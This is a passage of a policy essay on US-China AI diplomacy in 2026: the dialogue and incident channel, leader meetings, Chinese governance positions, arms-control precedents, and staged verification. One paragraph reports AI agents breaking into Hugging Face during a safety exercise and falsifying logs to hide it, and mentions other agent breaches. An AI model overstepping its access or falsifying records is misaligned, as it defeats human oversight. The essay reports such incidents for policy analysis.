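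The new dialogue started slowly. In July, officials were still choosing dates in September for the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators then discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026), who had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

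After the visit, which ended on 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
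|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two texts are so alike that the negotiators probably agreed on the wording, except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI". A Reuters report carried in NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* describes the ministry as valuing the American term,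 which makes the same statement sound warmer.

In a treaty, a rule about "super intelligence" would cover translation software if the term meant AI in general, but it might cover nothing that exists yet if the term had the narrower meaning researchers give it. Negotiators could avoid arguing over the term by defining the regulated systems by training compute or by specific capabilities.

The incident channel is also undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's examples of dangers the talks could cover included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber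 and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

A channel like this could help even without a treaty. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before Chinese commanders responded. But neither published text requires a government to report anything, and a government that had caused an embarrassing accident would have reason to keep quiet.

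The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. American negotiators may therefore see the talks as an alternative to a global system, while Chinese negotiators may see them as a step towards one.

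### What was written down in Shenzhen, and what was not

Nine days before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a modest step towards verification, because inspectors from two countries can't agree on whether a model is dangerous if they measure danger differently.

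Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, and the agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cites the Chinese readout as saying that both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI, but Xinhua's English text doesn't report that pledge.

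#### Bessent's account

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed on something more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

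China's silence is only weak evidence that Bessent was wrong. Beijing's account also left out the trade truce and the dispute over chips, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a news analysis. The principle also fits what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 and what Li told the summit in Spain. But Global Times reports that Trump, Xi and Putin issued a written declaration on nuclear risks that same day, so Trump and Xi could have put a sentence about AI in writing if both had wanted to. Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi as an agreement.

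Even if he reported it accurately, the rule would leave a lot undecided. An officer is "involved" whether he checks every target or approves a list of two hundred in a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain human. The rule would also not limit how capable a military AI system could become.

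#### Trump's joint guardrails

Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, announced at his press conference on 20 November that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". But WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have meant the military principle that Bessent had described, or something not yet negotiated. Without more detail, a senator could not judge whether China would be accepting the same limits as the United States.

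Some analysts doubt that the meetings will produce results. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, thinks Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". A government that is behind has some reason to prefer talks without results if they discourage its rival from imposing further restrictions. But the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week, so if that was the plan, it was not working well. It is unclear whether the exchange on AI promised for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting. The exchange's next sessions, and any use of the incident channel, would be better evidence of China's intentions than the friendly tone of the meeting in Shenzhen.

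#### The December meeting in Miami

The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at a Trump family resort near Miami (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). In September the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the two presidents intended to attend each other's summits. On 5 December, RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported Trump as saying that Xi would come. At about the same time, RMF24's Polish report *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* said he had promised only that China would be represented in some way.

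The G20 is unlikely to produce AI rules, because the United States has asked it not to govern the technology. As early as July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. If the presidents put the military principle or the guardrails in writing there, they will probably do so in a separate bilateral text.

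### China's official position

Chinese officials have been fairly consistent about AI governance since October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for AI to remain under human control, so Xi's remark in Shenzhen repeated a three-year-old position. It also declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposed "technological monopolies", and supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

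China has good reasons to prefer the United Nations. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where many developing countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it. Few countries there defend American export controls. Li told the summit in Spain that military AI also needs rules based on "broad consensus", with a role for the United Nations.

That position leaves little room for a general slowdown. Chinese officials talk about "orderly" development and about closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and both aims imply that AI will keep advancing. A pause at today's level would also leave China behind the United States, which is hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop. Chinese leaders might still accept a ceiling on AI capabilities if it were high enough for China to catch up before it applied, or a ban on something neither country has built. Their general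 statements don't show how they would respond to either offer.

### An AI organisation without the United States

China has created an international AI body that the United States has not joined. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The other 28 countries are probably the partners, mainly from the Global South, that Asia Times says China gained that week.

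The organisation is an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. It is not part of the United Nations, though its agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter. The agreement is a treaty, but the members' duties under it may be mostly about running the organisation. China Daily lists broad aims, such as promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and equitable", and mentions no power to inspect data centres or limit training.

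If the organisation adopted a binding ceiling on training compute, the ceiling would in practice bind China and leave the United States free, since most other members have no frontier developers. A Chinese official could object that the rule would let the United States win the AI race. This is the participation problem from China's side, and having 28 other members in the organisation would not solve it.

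In the worked example, restraining itself alone would be a poor bargain for China. If binding China alone raised the American chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.95, restraint would be worth at most about 0.27 to China, compared with $0.46(1-p)$ for an open race. Even if Chinese restraint removed all the danger, China would have to put the risk of catastrophe in a race above about 42% before it gained by acting alone. Chinese restraint would probably remove less of the danger than American restraint, because the most advanced systems are American. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, China would be worse off restraining itself, however high its leaders thought the risk was.

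Even a Chinese government that wanted mutual restraint would avoid binding itself through a body the United States had not joined. The organisation's lack of limits therefore doesn't prove on its own that China will never accept any, though American critics could take it that way. A conditional offer of equal limits would test both countries' intentions.

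## The diplomatic conditions under which both might join

An offer of equal limits can succeed only if leaders in Washington and Beijing both want the limits, believe the other side will keep to them, and can get them approved at home. The table breaks these requirements into five conditions. One is some shared fear of AI, without which the other four help little.

| Condition | Sign of progress | Early December 2026 |
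|---|---|---|
| Both governments think uncontrolled AI threatens them | Each holds back its own developers for safety's sake, at some cost | Both voice concern, but neither has ordered a slowdown |
| The gap between them makes a deal attractive to both | Each proposes a limit that would constrain its own best models | No public proposal from either |
| Each has enough assurance about the other | Each lets the other's experts check a site or repeat a test | Only an expected exchange on testing methods |
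| The bargain is wide enough, but can survive other disputes | AI talks continue through a quarrel over chips, trade or Taiwan | Partly met, since the leaders met days after new chip controls |
| Leaders can ratify the deal and keep it | Senators from both parties back specific terms, and China writes the same terms into its own law | Not met |

### Whether hotlines lead to limits

Some of the hope for the new US-China incident channel rests on a Cold War precedent. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two countries agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. In May 1972 they signed their first limits on strategic arms, known as SALT I. One agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for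 five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against such missiles.

The 1963 hotline probably did little to produce the 1972 limits. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, going from a few dozen long-range missiles on its own territory in 1962 to about 1,600 land-based launchers, compared with America's 1,054. Both countries also had satellites that could count launchers, so neither had to admit inspectors. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971 and have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, yet they have never agreed to limit their arsenals.

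Talking can still change what a government wants. In 1967 American officials tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. He rejected the idea, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. (The American decision to build defences of its own may have persuaded Moscow more than the argument did.)

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other without restraining them. Governments can easily drop such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European military transparency agreement. Channels can also fail when they are most needed. After the United States shot down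 a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Why China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992

China and the United States have never had a nuclear crisis like the one over Cuba. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks this matters a great deal. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that the missile crisis gave American and Russian leaders a "visceral sense of responsibility" that Chinese leaders had no similar reason to acquire. He also writes that nuclear negotiations with Moscow had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. That is slightly too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

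China had other reasons to stay out of nuclear arms control. In the 1960s it condemned the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as attempts to protect a superpower monopoly. It was far behind, and a freeze would have kept it there. In 1982 it said it would join talks on cuts after Washington and Moscow had halved their arsenals, but it dropped that figure once the two began negotiating cuts of about that size. China still says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. Arms Control Today describes this formula as a longstanding justification for avoiding substantive nuclear arms control.

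China joined the NPT in March 1992. By then it wanted to recover the diplomatic standing it had lost after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. The terms were also generous to China, because the treaty recognises countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and sets no ceiling on their arsenals. This has allowed China to more than double its own arsenal since joining.

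The introduction to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* suggests the NPT as a possible model for negotiating AI safety. China's record suggests that it would more readily join a treaty that recognised it as a leading AI power and kept dangerous systems from spreading to others than one that limited its own training. But a non-proliferation treaty of this kind would be awkward for China, which tells developing countries they have an equal right to AI, and it wouldn't slow AI development in either China or the United States.

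### A danger both governments fear

A government that thinks AI could overthrow or destroy it has a reason to want restraint even from its own developers. Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders are starting to think this way. In September 2026, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official said the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

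Chinese researchers also take the subject seriously. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. The Wire China quotes a writer who toured Chinese research institutes and technology companies and was surprised that people there brought up AI safety unprompted.

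The main doubt is whether the two governments fear the same thing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says Chinese leaders don't see AI as an existential threat to humanity. Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect AI to improve itself beyond human control any time soon, and Beijing worries more that someone will use AI to start a mass movement against the Party. If Chan is right, Beijing can respond with censorship and tighter control of Chinese models, neither of which requires a treaty.

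China would need American help to join if it feared that Washington might use AI to bring down the Communist Party. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends reassuring Beijing that the United States does not mean to destabilise its authority. The United States would give up little computing power by doing so, but an American president might find it hard to say in public.

#### Whether the rogue agents of 2026 changed minds

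VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

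These incidents probably made it easier to agree on the incident channel in September, but they did not persuade either government to slow down. Parts of the Trump administration were alarmed enough by the newest models to support a loose federal framework for releasing them, as the Los Angeles Times reports, but Trump repeatedly rejected calls for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering" when an American researcher's warning started a public debate.

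Beijing also had reason to see the incidents as an American problem, since the agents came from American companies. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* attributes them to poorly designed testing environments, which developers can fix without stopping work on more capable systems.

A closer parallel to the missile crisis may have come that spring. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing almost went to war over an intelligence report that AI had produced and that turned out to be false. An incident like that threatens both governments, but it could also lead them to blame each other, and McGuire warns that waiting for a worse one means gambling on a disaster.

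### A gap that makes a deal attractive

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published during Xi's September visit, McGuire argues that strategic arms control works only between equals or after one side has given up competing. SALT II, START and New START set identical ceilings for both sides. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missiles but didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union accepted the lopsided 1987 missile treaty because Gorbachev had concluded that it could not afford to continue the race.

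McGuire puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and thinks much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then accept a deal in return for even modest limits on American AI, and would keep to it for fear that superior American models could detect cheating and help Washington retaliate.

The 1963 test ban fits his account poorly. The United States then had six or seven nuclear warheads for every Soviet one, so the two were not equals, and the Soviet Union had not given up. McGuire points out that both sides accepted identical limits after they had already carried out a great many tests. That explains why they could agree, but it also suggests that countries can agree to a limit that doesn't change the overall balance before they reach parity or one side surrenders.

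A more serious problem for McGuire's strategy is that Chinese strategists know what happened to the Soviet Union. He reports that leading Chinese military thinkers believe arms control concessions contributed to its decline. An American columnist who praised the Cold War example at a meeting in Beijing got the reply, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*). Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favours pressuring China, by threatening "throttling", but thinks it will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

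China also has a reason to wait. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China seems to be closing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity much faster than the United States. A ceiling imposed now would take effect just as those advantages began to matter.

The worked example suggests that agreeing on who is likely to win may matter as much as the size of the gap. If a country puts its chance of winning at $w$, racing is worth $(0.2+1.3w)(1-p)$ to it, while a joint treaty is worth 2 to the two countries together. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe, $p$, at 10%, but the United States gives itself an 80% chance of winning and China gives itself 60%. Racing then seems worth about 1.12 to the United States and 0.88 to China, almost exactly 2 in total. If either became more confident, no division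 of the gains would satisfy both.

At a 30% risk, each country could give itself a 90% chance of winning and a bargain would still be possible. Shared alarm can therefore offset a lot of overconfidence. The two countries have less room to disagree about the likely winner when they are clearly level or when one is very far ahead. The present gap may therefore be the worst one for a treaty, because Washington sees it as a lead to protect and Beijing thinks it can close it.

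### Enough assurance about the other side

David Sacks, one of Trump's top AI advisers, rejects any comparison with the Soviet Union because nobody could verify whether China was keeping its commitments. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said that China had already rejected a slowdown.

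Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that trust is missing and that perfect verification is impossible. She proposes a pact that would make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that both sides would prefer to comply. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual growth in chip use. When those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, specified development work would slow or stop.

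Outsiders could see some of this, because a large increase in computing power is hard to hide. They could not see how much of a company's research was done by AI unless the company gave them access. Wagman thinks independent evaluators inside companies could provide part of the answer, but she acknowledges that this would not show Washington what Beijing is doing.

The brakes also raise a timing problem. If each country had to stop when its own models showed the warning signs, the United States would stop first because it is ahead. China could keep working for about seven months, on Finke's working figure, before its models showed the same signs, and by then the American lead would be gone. To avoid this, the pact would have to stop both countries when either one's models showed the signs. If an American company's models showed them first, China would have to halt work on systems that were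 not yet dangerous.

Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed grading AI risks by level and matching a response to each, which might make it easier for both the United States and China to join. The lower levels could require only a notice or extra tests, so the two countries could practise before either had to stop work. They would still have to agree on how to measure each level, and a government that was behind in AI might want the higher levels to start later.

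The Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman chaired a risk group, is a partial precedent. It is an international body that sets standards against money laundering. Its standards are not a treaty, but the United States and China both belong to it, and it puts pressure on countries by publicly listing those with weak controls. A listing can badly hurt a small economy, but it would be much less of a threat to the United States or China, which have the two largest.

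Practical trials could do more than arguments to show whether each side can be sure enough that the other is complying. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but for years the US Senate didn't approve it, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on new measurement and inspection rules, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990. An equivalent for AI would be a joint check by the United States and China of one declared data centre in each country.

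### A bargain wide enough to include chips, trade or Taiwan

Adding other subjects to a negotiation lets a country that gains a lot from a treaty compensate one that gains little. In the worked example, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the United States would need something extra worth about 0.12 to accept an equal treaty. China would gain almost 0.59 from the same treaty, so it could provide that and still benefit, perhaps by guaranteeing a supply of critical minerals. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times, so a permanent end to the ban would have some value.

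In the best-known proposed exchange, "chips for safety", Washington would ease its export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says the United States should reject this, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain to end AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. At the Geneva talks that year, only the Americans brought technical experts. Singer would keep the new talks narrow, and McGuire would exclude export controls from them.

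Linking an AI treaty to other disputes is risky. Lyndon Johnson was about to announce talks on strategic arms when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and the talks began more than a year late. In July 2024, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. If an AI treaty depended on American policy toward Taiwan, every arms sale could endanger it. Many senators would also refuse to trade Taiwan's security for limits on AI.

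A very narrow deal might give one side too little reason to sign. Negotiators could instead cover more issues through separate agreements concluded at about the same time, so that if one failed, the others could survive. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement a few months after agreeing to limit strategic arms. The Soviet Union abandoned the trade agreement in January 1975, after Congress tied better trade terms to freedom of emigration, but the arms limits stayed in force.

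AI talks will soon face a test of this kind. The trade truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Leaders who can ratify a deal and keep it

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a weak basis for a treaty, because Trump has two years left in office and Xi, though he has no term limit, is 73. Chinese leaders also remember the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which China helped to negotiate. Barack Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

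Senate approval would make a deal harder to abandon, but it is hard to get. Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, so he would need many Democratic votes. He might still have a better chance than a Democratic president, because Republican senators would find it harder to accuse him of weakness toward China. In 1988, under Reagan, the Senate approved the missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5.

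Congress could also approve an AI agreement by a joint resolution, which needs majorities in both houses, as it did for the missile freeze with the Soviet Union in 1972. In that resolution, Congress asked that any future treaty not limit the United States to lower weapons levels than the Soviet Union. Today's senators would probably ask for the same protection against China.

The administration is divided over whether to negotiate with Beijing at all, according to the Los Angeles Times. Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. That report appeared the same day he told the APEC summit he opposed "globalist regulation".

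In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it is very unlikely to defy Xi. Ratification would therefore be weak evidence that China would keep the deal after Xi changed his mind or left power. It would be more reassuring if the army and the security services took part in the talks, because they would have to carry out many of the promises.

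### From incident notices to verified limits

VOA reports that McGuire told a panel the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship can accommodate. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) leaves more room for cooperation, at least in the rest of its title, "Don't count them out either." Even if McGuire is right about the present, the two governments could move toward limits in stages and stop if a condition failed.

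1. Each government notifies the other of serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents.
2. They compare methods for testing models. Singer suggests starting with "red teams", testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not let either side share its techniques for extracting sensitive data or specialist biological knowledge. China Books Review's *Before parity* adds that they could extend their principle of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse.
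3. They agree on warning signs and on a graded response to each, which at first they carry out voluntarily.
4. They declare their large data centres to each other and hold trial inspections.
5. They pause the same kind of training for a short, fixed period while inspectors watch both.
6. They ratify limits that begin for both on the same day.

If China ignored the notices, the United States would lose very little by sending them, and they might still prevent a misunderstanding. Shared testing carries some risk of revealing secrets, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Declaring its data centres unilaterally would be riskier for the United States, because it could help China target them.

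China's absence would start to affect the race at the joint pause, when the American lead would begin to shrink if the United States held back and China did not. The lead would begin to shrink earlier if governments made the responses to warning signs automatic, because American models would probably trigger those responses first.
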